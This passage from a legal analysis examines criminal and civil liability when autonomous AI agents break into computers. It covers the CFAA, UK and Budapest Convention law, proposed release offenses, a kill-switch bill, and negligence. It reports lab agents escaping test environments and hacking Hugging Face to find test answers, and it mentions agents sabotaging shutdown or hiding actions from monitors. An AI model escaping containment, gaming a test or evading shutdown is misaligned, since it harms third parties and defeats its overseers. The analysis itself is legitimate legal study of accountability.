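| Other damage, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorization, and causing damage and loss as a result | 1 year |

The listed harms are losses of at least $5,000 within a year, interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, damage to a government computer used for justice, defense or national security, and damage to ten or more computers within a year. Someone with an earlier conviction under the statute faces up to 20 years for intentional or reckless damage.

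These thresholds are low. Loss includes the cost of responding to a break-in, so two investigators who each charge $300 an hour would cost more than $5,000 in nine hours. Federal prosecutors can also add together the losses from a related course of conduct. If 25 sites had each spent $200 on the Morris worm, the smallest amount in that case, their combined losses would have met the $5,000 threshold.

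"Damage" is narrower than "loss". It means an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. An agent that copies a customer list without changing it has arguably damaged nothing, even if the firm spends $50,000 investigating. Prosecutors would then have to charge the offense of obtaining information, which requires intentional access, not just recklessness.

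Recklessness matters in only two places in the CFAA. Someone who intentionally breaks into a computer can be convicted for damage they recklessly cause as a result, and someone who intentionally damages a computer can receive a longer sentence if they recklessly cause injury or death. Both provisions require the defendant to have intended to do something illegal to a computer, so recklessly causing a break-in is not a CFAA offense.

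Prosecutors must also show that the access was unauthorized. An older Justice Department manual, *Prosecuting Computer Crimes*, distinguishes outsiders, who have no right to use a computer, from insiders, who have some right to use it but exceed that right. The law is less clear when an agent merely breaks a website's rules. The manual cites a 1998 ruling that America Online members who sent bulk email against the company's terms had acted without authorization, but another court noted two years later that no other published decision had read the law that way. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search had not exceeded his authorized access. After that decision, an agent that earns money by sending spam from ordinary email accounts is probably not hacking.

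An agent might also steal by lying to people, without breaking into any computer. Berris (2023), in *Cybercrime and the Law*, suggests using the federal wire fraud statute for electronic fraud that involves no unauthorized access. The maximum sentence under that statute is normally 20 years in prison, longer than for most CFAA offenses. But the statute applies to people who knowingly take part in a scheme to defraud, and someone who told an agent only to earn money could deny having such a scheme.

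### Someone who orders a break-in

A person who orders an AI agent to break into a computer is guilty if the agent does it, and the fact that software did the work makes little difference. Morris's worm selected computers and guessed passwords without further help from him, and the courts treated its break-ins as his. Section 2 of Title 18 also punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if that person did it directly.

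Section 2 reflects an older doctrine about innocent instruments. If a poisoner asks an unsuspecting courier to deliver poisoned chocolates, the poisoner, not the courier, is guilty of the killing. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies the doctrine to people whom an AI agent hires through freelance platforms. For example, an agent might pay a freelancer to plug a small device into an office network. A freelancer who thinks this is routine maintenance has no criminal intent, but that does not protect the person who told the agent to get into the network.

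A person can intend for an AI agent to break into a computer without telling it how. Someone who writes "get me their price list by Friday, I don't care how" may well intend a break-in. The prompt may not even have to name a target, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires intentional access to "a protected computer", not any particular one. The prompt is only evidence of what the person wanted, and prosecutors could also point to hacking tools the person supplied or safety guardrails the person removed.

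A person who intends the agent to break in bears much of the risk of what it does next. Suppose the agent enters a competitor's network to copy a price list and crashes the order system as it leaves. The person faces up to five years in prison if they were reckless about the crash and it cost the competitor $5,000, and up to one year if the crash was a complete surprise. This follows the approach of the *Morris* case.

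A person who releases an agent to commit a CFAA offense can be charged with attempt even if the agent fails. An attempt carries the same maximum sentence as the completed offense, and for intentional damage the ten-year maximum applies if success would have caused a listed harm. Prosecutors therefore need not wait for an agent to succeed, if they can find the person who gave the order. Conspiracy charges are less useful to them because conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, and an AI agent is not a person.

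### Someone who only expects one

The person with the rented servers is a much harder case. They gave a lawful instruction and would be equally happy if the agent earned its money by translating documents, but they think it will probably break into something. Krook calls the result a "responsibility gap". The agent that broke in cannot have a guilty mind in law, and the person, who can, did not choose the break-in.

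The answer may depend on how sure the person is that the agent will break into a computer. If they are practically certain, prosecutors can argue that they intended the break-in. Courts have traditionally treated people as intending results that they know are practically certain, even if those results are not their aim. In this sense, someone who blows up an airplane for the insurance money intends to kill the passengers. The defense could reply that practical certainty isn't enough, because the Senate report on the 1986 version of the CFAA described intentional conduct as a person's "conscious objective".

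If the person thinks there is a 30% chance of a break-in, the argument for intent is very weak. The person is reckless, but the CFAA does not punish recklessness about whether a break-in will happen. Oddly, someone who tells an agent to peek at a neighbor's calendar commits a federal crime if the agent succeeds. But someone who releases an agent believing there is a 30% chance it will wreck a hospital's network may commit no offense under the CFAA, even if it does.

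Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also described a high standard. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), he said that a company or individual would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Under the Model Penal Code, substantial certainty is closer to knowledge than to recklessness. If Calo is right that prosecutors must prove substantial certainty, they will fail to convict most people who only suspect what their agent might do.

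The number of agents also matters. Suppose that each agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a computer and that somebody releases 1,000 of them. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

and the expected number of break-ins is about ten. The person knows almost for certain that break-ins will happen, although each agent will probably cause none. Courts are usually reluctant to infer intent from statistics like these. A company that builds enough bridges can be practically certain that a worker will eventually die, and the law does not treat it as having intentionally killed anybody. But bridges are useful and builders take precautions. A jury might have less sympathy for someone who released a thousand agents and threw away the passwords.

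Prosecutors might instead argue willful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires defendants to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to deliberately avoid learning it. Someone who releases an agent suspecting a 30% chance that it will break into a computer probably doesn't meet the first requirement. The second is hard to apply because the break-in has not happened on the day of the release, so there is no fact about it to avoid learning.

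Willful blindness fits better if the person avoids information that already exists. They might refuse to read test results that would show how often the agent hacks other systems. They might also delete complaints about the agent unread and then pay for another month on its server. That payment would be a new act by someone the law may treat as knowing about the break-ins. Prosecutors can't use this argument against a person who gave up the wallet and the passwords on the first day, because that person makes no later payment. Even where the doctrine applies, it establishes only knowledge, and prosecutors would still have to argue that knowledge amounts to intent.

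The doctrine of innocent instruments does not fill the gap either. It allows a court to treat the agent's act as the releaser's own, but section 2 of Title 18 requires that the releaser willfully caused the act. Attempt law does not help prosecutors either, because a person generally cannot attempt a crime without intending to commit it. Both doctrines are useful against someone who ordered a break-in, but neither supplies the required intent when the releaser only suspected that the agent might commit one.

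The person with the rented servers could still be convicted. Jurors might infer that someone who built an agent to survive without supervision, made it impossible to stop, and then hid had wanted it to commit crimes all along. A chat message such as "it'll start robbing people within a week" would help prove that the person expected crimes. An agreement to share the stolen money would help much more, because it suggests that crime was the purpose. But an experimenter who kept a diary of sincere hopes that the agent would act honestly would have a good defense to a CFAA charge.

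### The laboratories

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

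Other disclosures followed. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked into three organizations during testing. A Meta model reached the internet because of what the company called a misconfiguration and hacked another company, and Google later disclosed a similar incident. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27.

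Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thinks the OpenAI incidents look very much like crimes. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his suggestion at a Senate hearing to take any of the long reports on the incidents and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Ohm said the result would read like an indictment containing "the defendant's own confession of guilt".

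Substituting a human employee for the AI agent shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds the missing legal element, intent. An employee who breaks into a company intends to do so, and the law can often attribute that intent to the employer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, made the same comparison and drew a different conclusion, according to eNCA. He wrote that OpenAI would be liable for an employee who hacked Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently, at least for now.

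Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. Under department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that defendants knew, when they acted, the facts that made the access unauthorized. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face break-in from Hugging Face, days after it began. Kiran Raj, a former senior department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to call the break-ins intentional, and that an agent's intentions would be hard to attribute to a company.

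Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specializes in AI governance, disagrees. Kajunju told Johnson that the first company to have such an accident could say it hadn't known its agents were capable of this, but that nobody can say so after the second, third or fourth incident. This is a strong argument that later accidents are foreseeable, and it may show recklessness, but it's a weaker argument that a company knows a particular test will go wrong. OpenAI's security team found the Medicare break-in while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If 80 incidents came from two billion runs, the rate was one in 25 million. A company with those figures could be practically certain that an agent would escape in some future run, but would have no reason to expect it in any particular one. It has the same problem as the person with a thousand agents, on a far larger scale,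 though it has a much better claim to be taking precautions.

Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and might want to make an example of one. The CFAA would be hard to use, because its reckless-damage offense requires an intentional break-in first. Zweiback's suggestion that the department might make an example of a company is more plausible, since prosecutors who want to test a new theory will look for a sympathetic victim and a defendant who behaved badly.

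Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive at the software company Ivanti, compared a careless AI company to a tiger owner who did not lock the cage. The comparison works better in a lawsuit for damages than in a CFAA prosecution, because failing to lock a cage is not the same as intending an attack. The laboratories are also a poor guide to how a court would treat a releaser, because they tried to contain their agents and did it badly, whereas a releaser deliberately frees an agent and gives up the means of regaining control. A releaser could still use Raj's argument that nobody intended a particular break-in, but could hardly call the loss of control an accident.

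### What enforcement has looked like so far

On June 2, 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 instructs the attorney general to prioritize identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud prosecutions of anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". This includes people who use AI agents to unlawfully access data that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

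Section 4 concerns the enforcement of existing laws and does not create a new crime, so prosecutors still have to prove every element of those laws. Section 4's wording clearly fits someone who orders a break-in, but it fits poorly when someone sets an agent running and merely suspects that it will hack, because it is debatable whether that person "utilizes" AI to hack. A president cannot fix this by executive order, since only Congress can change the mental state that the CFAA requires.

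FBI Director Kash Patel made a similar distinction in September. Asked by a senator about rogue models, he said the bureau should spend its resources on people who create them "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", according to Tucker. He added that it should not punish people who lawfully created something that a criminal then changed and distributed. This would reassure companies that publish open-weight models, but it leaves the legal position of the person with the rented servers uncertain, since they may have changed a model without intending a crime. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, saying his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

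Such priorities affect deterrence through the chance of a charge. In the first section's example, a 10% chance of identification produced an expected cost of $30,000, enough to deter someone who valued the release at $20,000. If prosecutors think that intent is too hard to prove and charge only 20% of identified releasers instead of 80%, with everything else unchanged, the expected cost falls to

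0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75 × $500,000 = $7,500

and the threat fails. Raising the maximum sentence would do little about the cause, which is that the conduct may not fit the offense.

By late September, the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation into the laboratory incidents, and as of early December 2026, no criminal charges over them were publicly known. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in the summer that the company would not take legal action for the time being, and called for changes to the law.

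State governments have done more. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A group of 15 states demanded information about the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened its own investigation in September and sued on November 16.

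California's suit is civil, and the heading of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not a hacking statute. The complaint accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, which is much easier to prove than that it knew its agents would attack Hugging Face. Proving that the attack was foreseeable would also fall well short of proving the intent that a CFAA prosecution needs.

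California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

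California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the combined penalties would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. The court orders probably matter more than the penalties, but they would be useless against someone who cannot control the agent they released.

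Australia is considering new legislation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties".

### Recklessness in Britain, intention in the Budapest Convention

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 gives prosecutors broader grounds for a charge than the CFAA does. Section 3 covers a person who does an unauthorized act in relation to a computer, knows that it is unauthorized, and either intends to impair the computer or is reckless about impairing it. Parliament added recklessness in 2006, and the recklessness need not relate to any particular computer. Prosecutors also do not have to show that the person intentionally gained access to anything. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

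The Act also treats a person who causes an act to be done as having done it. If an agent crashes a hospital's computers, a prosecutor could therefore argue that the person who released it caused an unauthorized act on those computers and was reckless about the result. Under the CFAA, a prosecutor would first have to prove an intentional break-in or intentional damage.

The British law raises a separate problem because it requires the person to know, at the time of the act, that it is unauthorized. Starting an agent on one's own rented server is authorized. The unauthorized act comes later, when the agent interferes with the hospital. A prosecutor could argue that it is enough for the releaser to have known from the start that any such interference would be unauthorized. The defense would answer that people cannot know an act is unauthorized if they don't know whether it will happen. If a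 court accepted the prosecutor's reading, the law would cover the person who expected a 30% chance of a break-in, but the defense's reading would protect that person almost as well as the CFAA does.

Section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015, covers unauthorized acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. The maximum sentence is normally 14 years in prison, but it is life for certain kinds of harm, including serious damage to national security. Prosecutors need only prove that the person was reckless about the damage, but they again have to prove that the person knew the act was unauthorized.

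Neither section would cover a laboratory worker who left a test environment open by mistake and never thought about the danger. They also would not help much with an agent that only reads private files. Reading files without permission would normally fall under section 1 of the Act, which requires an intention to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorized.

The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, requires its members to outlaw several kinds of computer crime, including illegal access, interference with data, and seriously hindering the operation of a computer system. This requirement covers only intentional acts. Members must also punish people who intentionally aid these crimes or attempt some of them. They can choose to punish recklessness too, as the United Kingdom has, but the Convention doesn't require it.

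The Convention's drafters left the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national law, so it can cover more conduct than the word suggests. Courts in several European countries recognize a form of intent that falls between knowledge and American recklessness. Under Dutch law, for instance, people can intend a result if they knowingly accept a considerable chance that it will occur. A Dutch court might find that somebody who released an agent expecting it to break into computers had accepted that chance. The reasoning would resemble that in the Kournikova case, where the court relied on what Jan de Wit must have known about viruses.

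The Convention also covers companies whose poor supervision makes a crime possible, but only when a natural person commits the crime for the company's benefit while acting under its authority. The laboratory incidents seem to involve poor supervision of this kind, but an AI agent is not a natural person. If a country adopted only the Convention's minimum, its law would not cover a company whose agent broke into computers without any employee intending it.

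These differences could protect some releasers, depending on where they live. An American might release an agent that crashes a British hospital's computers, having realized that something like this could happen but not wanting it to. British prosecutors could argue that the release was an offense under section 3, while American prosecutors might have no CFAA offense to charge. Britain might then be unable to get the releaser extradited, for the same reason that de Guzman's extradition was unlikely.

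## Proposals for new crimes of releasing or failing to contain an agent

An American who releases an agent, thinking there is a 30% chance it will break into somebody's computer, may commit no crime under the CFAA. Three kinds of new law could cover more of these cases. An endangerment offense would punish the release itself, before any harm occurs. A failure-to-prevent offense would punish a company whose AI system causes serious harm, unless the company took reasonable precautions. An attribution rule would treat an agent's acts as those of the company that controls it, as the law already does with employees' acts.

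### Punishing the release itself

Many American states already have a general endangerment offense based on the Model Penal Code, which makes it a misdemeanor to recklessly do something that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury. A driver who races down a crowded street commits the offense even if nobody is hurt.

To convict the person with the rented servers of endangerment, prosecutors would have to show a risk of death or serious injury, so the risk that the agent will empty bank accounts doesn't count. They might argue that the agent could shut down a hospital's computers while looking for something to steal. They probably wouldn't have to name the hospital, because the offense's phrase "may place" seems to cover danger to people nobody can identify in advance, though some state courts have asked for proof of actual danger.

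The risk must also be substantial for the person to count as reckless. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent breaks into something, a 1% chance that its target is a hospital or something equally delicate, and a 5% chance that such a break-in seriously injures somebody. The overall risk is

0.30 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00015

or about 1 in 6,700. A jury might not consider that substantial. But if somebody releases 1,000 such agents, the chance that at least one causes a serious injury is about 14%, which is close to the risk in a round of Russian roulette. The Code sets no minimum percentage and asks jurors to consider why the defendant took the risk. A surgeon may take a 10% risk of killing a patient who would otherwise die, while curiosity about what an agent will do justifies much less.

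In a real case, nobody would know these percentages. Prosecutors would need safety test results for the model, reports of what it had done elsewhere, and evidence that the releaser had read both. If the agent spent ten days translating documents and then ran out of money, the releaser could still be guilty, but the danger would be much harder to prove.

The Code's less familiar offense of risking catastrophe fits better in one respect, because damage to property can count. It covers fire, explosives, poison gas and "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". A related provision punishes people who create such a danger and then recklessly fail to take reasonable measures against it. This might cover someone who released an agent, kept one working password and chose not to use it. But the drafters were thinking of floods and collapsing buildings, and a court might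 refuse to extend the offense to software. Only some states, including Pennsylvania, have adopted a version of it.

Reckless endangerment and risking catastrophe are both misdemeanors under the Code, with a maximum of one year in prison. If a misdemeanor conviction feels as bad as losing $100,000, instead of the first section's $500,000, then with a 10% chance of identification and a 60% chance of conviction after that, the expected cost is only

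0.10 × 0.60 × $100,000 = $6,000

and the threat fails against someone who values the release at $20,000. The sanction would have to feel like a loss of about $333,000 to succeed. A legislature that wants to deter releases therefore needs a more serious offense, as well as one that is easier to prove.

A legislature could also make releasing an uncontrolled AI agent a crime in itself, without requiring proof that the release endangered anybody. Lawyers call such crimes abstract endangerment offenses, and drunk driving is an example. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (Sachoulidou, 2024) considers an offense of "releasing an AI system with unlimited learning possibilities and without sufficient safeguards". Courts would not have to decide whether the release caused a particular harm, which can be very difficult when an AI system behaves unpredictably.

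"Unlimited learning possibilities" is a poor test for agents, because an agent can steal from people even if its model never learns anything new. A better offense would require that the defendant started an agent knowing that nobody would supervise it or could reliably stop it. These facts exist on the day of the release, and prosecutors could prove them from deleted passwords and server records. They would not have to show that the releaser expected a break-in, which is the main difficulty with the CFAA.

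Sachoulidou worries that an endangerment offense could hold back useful AI development and make too much conduct criminal. The first worry is weaker if the offense concerns giving up control of an AI system rather than the system's learning, since few useful products need to be impossible to switch off. But some of the builders Hu and colleagues interviewed want agents outside anyone's control as protection against censorship, and the offense would forbid some of what they hope to build.

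In 2018, a committee reviewing Singapore's Penal Code outlined a broader approach, with two possible offenses aimed at people who create risks by developing or operating computer programs (Singapore Academy of Law, 2021). Mondaq's *Overview Of Prospective Amendments To Singapore's Penal Code* explains that the proposal could make people who write, alter or use programs criminally liable even for negligence. This would cover someone who released an agent without ever thinking about the danger, but it could also cover a volunteer who made a careless mistake in a free program. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* cautions that regulation may sometimes be better at promoting safety without discouraging innovation.

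### The nearest enacted law

As of early December 2026, no publicly known law specifically makes it a crime for a private person to release an AI agent without a means of shutting it down. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very expensive models to be able to shut them down, but the governor vetoed it.

Italy has come closest to such a crime with Article 437-bis of its criminal code, which took effect on September 30, 2026, according to Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto*. The offense applies to people who design, train, produce, sell or professionally use "high-risk" AI systems (Rinaldini, 2026, *Intelligenza artificiale*). They commit a crime if they omit technical safety measures or human oversight and this creates a concrete danger to someone's life or safety, to public safety or to national security. The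 draft set prison terms of one to five years for endangering individuals and two to eight for endangering the public or the state. Gross negligence is enough for a conviction, with a reduced sentence.

Failing to provide human oversight is very close to what a releaser does. But the Italian law probably wouldn't cover the person with the rented servers, because it uses the European Union AI Act's definition of "high-risk". That definition depends largely on a system's purpose, with categories such as recruitment, critical infrastructure and border control. An agent with general instructions to earn money doesn't obviously belong to any of them. A hobbyist could also argue that the use wasn't professional, and endangering strangers' bank accounts would not be enough for the law to apply.

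Article 437-bis also punishes people who create the same kinds of danger by altering a high-risk system, with terms of up to ten years in the draft. This could apply to someone who strips the safety guardrails from an open-weight model, but only if the altered system counted as high-risk.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require certain companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally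 causing ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. After an incident, the department could order the company to slow the system or shut it down.

The penalties are civil and don't include prison. A company could pay up to $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation, or about $730 million over a year, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

A company has to meet several conditions before any of this applies. The table compares them with the person in the running example.

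| Condition | Does the person with the rented servers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Operates an AI system whose development used over $100 million of computing power | Possibly, if the open-weight model was that expensive |
| Offers the system to others through a hosted service or similar means | No |
| Earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | No |
| Does more than personal, academic or non-commercial work with it | Probably, since the agent is meant to earn money |

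The revenue condition alone excludes practically every individual, because an agent would have to earn almost $1.4 million a day for a year to meet it. The bill requires the department to update the definition of a covered company every year, so officials might lower the threshold. They could not remove the exemption for personal and non-commercial use, so an experimenter who released an agent purely out of curiosity would remain exempt.

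Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, as saying that advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch". Someone who releases an uncontrolled agent violates this principle more completely than any company does. The bill does not cover such people because it regulates the companies that sell access to AI, and those companies cannot switch off copies of a model that have already been downloaded.

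Even the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, might fall outside it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill's definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model. The government could argue that it was no longer a test once the agents reached another company's computers. The bill supports that argument by defining red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing".

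The bill had twelve cosponsors by October 19, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Punishing a failure to prevent harm

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposed a crime for AI companies in August. Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and a former lawyer in Australia, argues that the laboratories' break-ins were criminal in substance but that no existing offense squarely fits them. Prosecutors would have to prove two things:

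- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. Nobody would have to show that the system knew or intended anything.
- The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes using it inside the company, so a laboratory test would count.

The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe adapted this structure from section 199 of the United Kingdom's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that law, a large organization is guilty if an employee or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe's version replaces the associate's crime with harm done by an AI system.

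The burden of proof makes a large difference. Suppose jurors hear all the evidence and conclude that there is a 40% chance a company's safeguards were reasonable. If prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the safeguards were unreasonable, the jury would have to acquit. Under Slabe's proposal it would have to convict, because the company must show that its safeguards were more likely than not reasonable. Slabe justifies this burden on the grounds that the company holds the evidence. This is persuasive for a laboratory with billions of test records, which an outside investigator could spend years reading. But the rule also means that a company could be convicted even though jurors had serious doubts about whether it did anything wrong.

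Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because he thinks convicting a careful company would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express, and could deter useful work. He expects few convictions even under his own proposal and hopes mainly to change how companies behave, which is a reasonable hope for companies with lawyers, insurers and reputations.

The proposal fits a lone releaser badly because the offense applies to companies, and the person with the rented servers deployed an agent but did not develop the model. It might instead cover the company that published the model, since Slabe counts a public release as deployment. If the agent wrecked a hospital's network, that company might have to prove that it took reasonable precautions against misuse by strangers. A court could struggle to say which precautions, short of not publishing the model, would have been reasonable,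 because users can remove a model's guardrails so easily. A legislature could extend the offense to individuals who deploy agents. A releaser who had thrown away the passwords would then have almost no defense, but the law would still apply only after serious harm.

### Treating the agent as an employee

Paul Ohm suggested, as a thought experiment, replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the incident reports. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would make something similar the law. His *Employed Algorithms* defines an employed algorithm as one that a corporation substantially controls and substantially benefits from. If such an algorithm caused criminal or civil harm, the corporation would be liable as if a human employee had caused it.

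Diamantis argues in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that companies should be responsible for their algorithms for the same reasons they are responsible for their employees, because they benefit from the work and are in the best position to correct it. Otherwise, a company can reduce its legal exposure by replacing people with software. Diamantis (2019) would supply the missing mental state by treating the company as having whatever mental state a court would attribute to it if its employees had shown the same pattern of behavior.

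Slabe calls this an "elegant repair" but has three objections. The rule takes no account of precautions, so a careful company would be as guilty as a careless one. A pattern of behavior may be hard to prove, and METR, an organization that tests advanced AI systems, has described how complex and expensive such investigations are. Prosecutors would still have to match the AI system's actions to the elements of an existing crime, while Slabe's offense would require them to prove only harm and a connection to the company.

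The objection about precautions is weaker than it looks, because American law already holds companies responsible for employees who disobey careful instructions, and prosecutors can consider a company's precautions when deciding whether to bring charges. Proof would probably be easier in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, which formed a fairly clear pattern, than in one where a single agent copied one file. The objection about existing crimes seems strongest for harms that don't resemble anything a human employee would do.

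Diamantis's test is a poor fit for deliberate releases because it requires substantial control, which a releaser has given up. If a legislature extended the test to individuals, someone who kept the passwords and collected the profits might meet it, but someone who threw the passwords away would probably not. A rule for releasers would have to depend on who started the agent rather than who controls it when it commits a crime.

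### Vague definitions, researchers and free speech

People need to know in advance what a criminal law forbids, and American courts can strike down statutes that are too vague. A law that used the word "uncontrolled" could easily be challenged on this ground. If a hobbyist goes hiking for two weeks and leaves an agent running at home, with the only password on a laptop in a drawer, it is unclear whether the agent is uncontrolled. Requiring proof that the defendant knew nobody could reliably stop the agent would protect most people like this. Some cases would remain unclear, but courts routinely apply other imprecise standards, such as recklessness and reasonable care.

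noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026) reports that the European Union postponed its main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Industry observers quoted in Decode39's *AI, Italy goes criminal* complained that companies in Italy could face criminal charges before the technical standards are settled. This is a good objection to a crime defined by missing safety measures, but a much weaker one to a law that forbids knowingly making an agent impossible to stop.

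Open-source developers have a stronger objection to laws that punish making a dangerous tool, because someone who publishes a program for running agents cannot know what thousands of strangers will do with it. An offense limited to the person who sets the uncontrolled agent running would exempt most developers, but it would also exempt a developer who secretly hopes the program will be used to cause harm.

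In the United States, developers could also invoke the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A ban on publishing agent software would therefore face a serious First Amendment challenge. A ban on running an uncontrolled agent looks much safer from such a challenge, because it leaves everyone free to publish, read and discuss the code.

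Security researchers worry that prosecutors will mistake their work for an attack. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw and designed to avoid harming anybody. This policy would not protect someone who released an agent with no means of stopping it and called it research, because the release would not be designed to avoid harm. The policy also gives honest researchers only limited protection, because the department can change it, state prosecutors and private plaintiffs don't have to follow it, and it would not automatically apply to a new crime.

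Congress could instead write an exemption into the statute for people who test agents on isolated machines and keep a working way to stop them. The experiments by Shapira and colleagues would probably qualify. The exemption should depend on these precautions, because exempting anything called a test would protect a laboratory that left its test environment connected to the internet.

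## Civil liability for harm an agent does

If an AI agent empties a firm's bank account, the firm can sue without waiting for a prosecutor, and the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial. Negligence, the most common claim, doesn't require proof that anyone intended a break-in. Proving that intent is the main obstacle to convicting the person who released the agent under the CFAA. Damages also raise the expected cost of releasing an agent, because that person may have to pay them even if prosecutors don't act.

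### Negligence

To win a negligence case, a victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by acting carelessly, and thereby caused damage that the law compensates. Suppose the agent on the rented servers crashes a hospital's computers, injuring a patient, and steals $300,000 from a small firm.

The patient should have little trouble proving a duty, because people generally have to take reasonable care not to injure others physically. The firm may have a great deal of trouble. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law recognizes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. He gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. Under existing negligence doctrine, the consumer cannot recover from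 the developer or anyone else. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. His proposal concerns developers, but it would suit a releaser at least as well.

The firm could try other claims, but torts that resemble theft generally require the defendant to have meant to take or control the property, and the CFAA lets victims sue only over conduct it forbids. The most likely loss from an agent told to earn money may therefore be one of the hardest to recover.

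American courts often judge carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. Leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Imagine a company that could spend $50,000 on monitoring its agents, which would cut the chance of a $10 million harm from 2% to 0.5%. The monitoring would save

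(0.02 − 0.005) × $10,000,000 = $150,000

in expected harm, three times its cost, so omitting it is careless. If the monitoring cost $200,000, a company could reasonably do without it.

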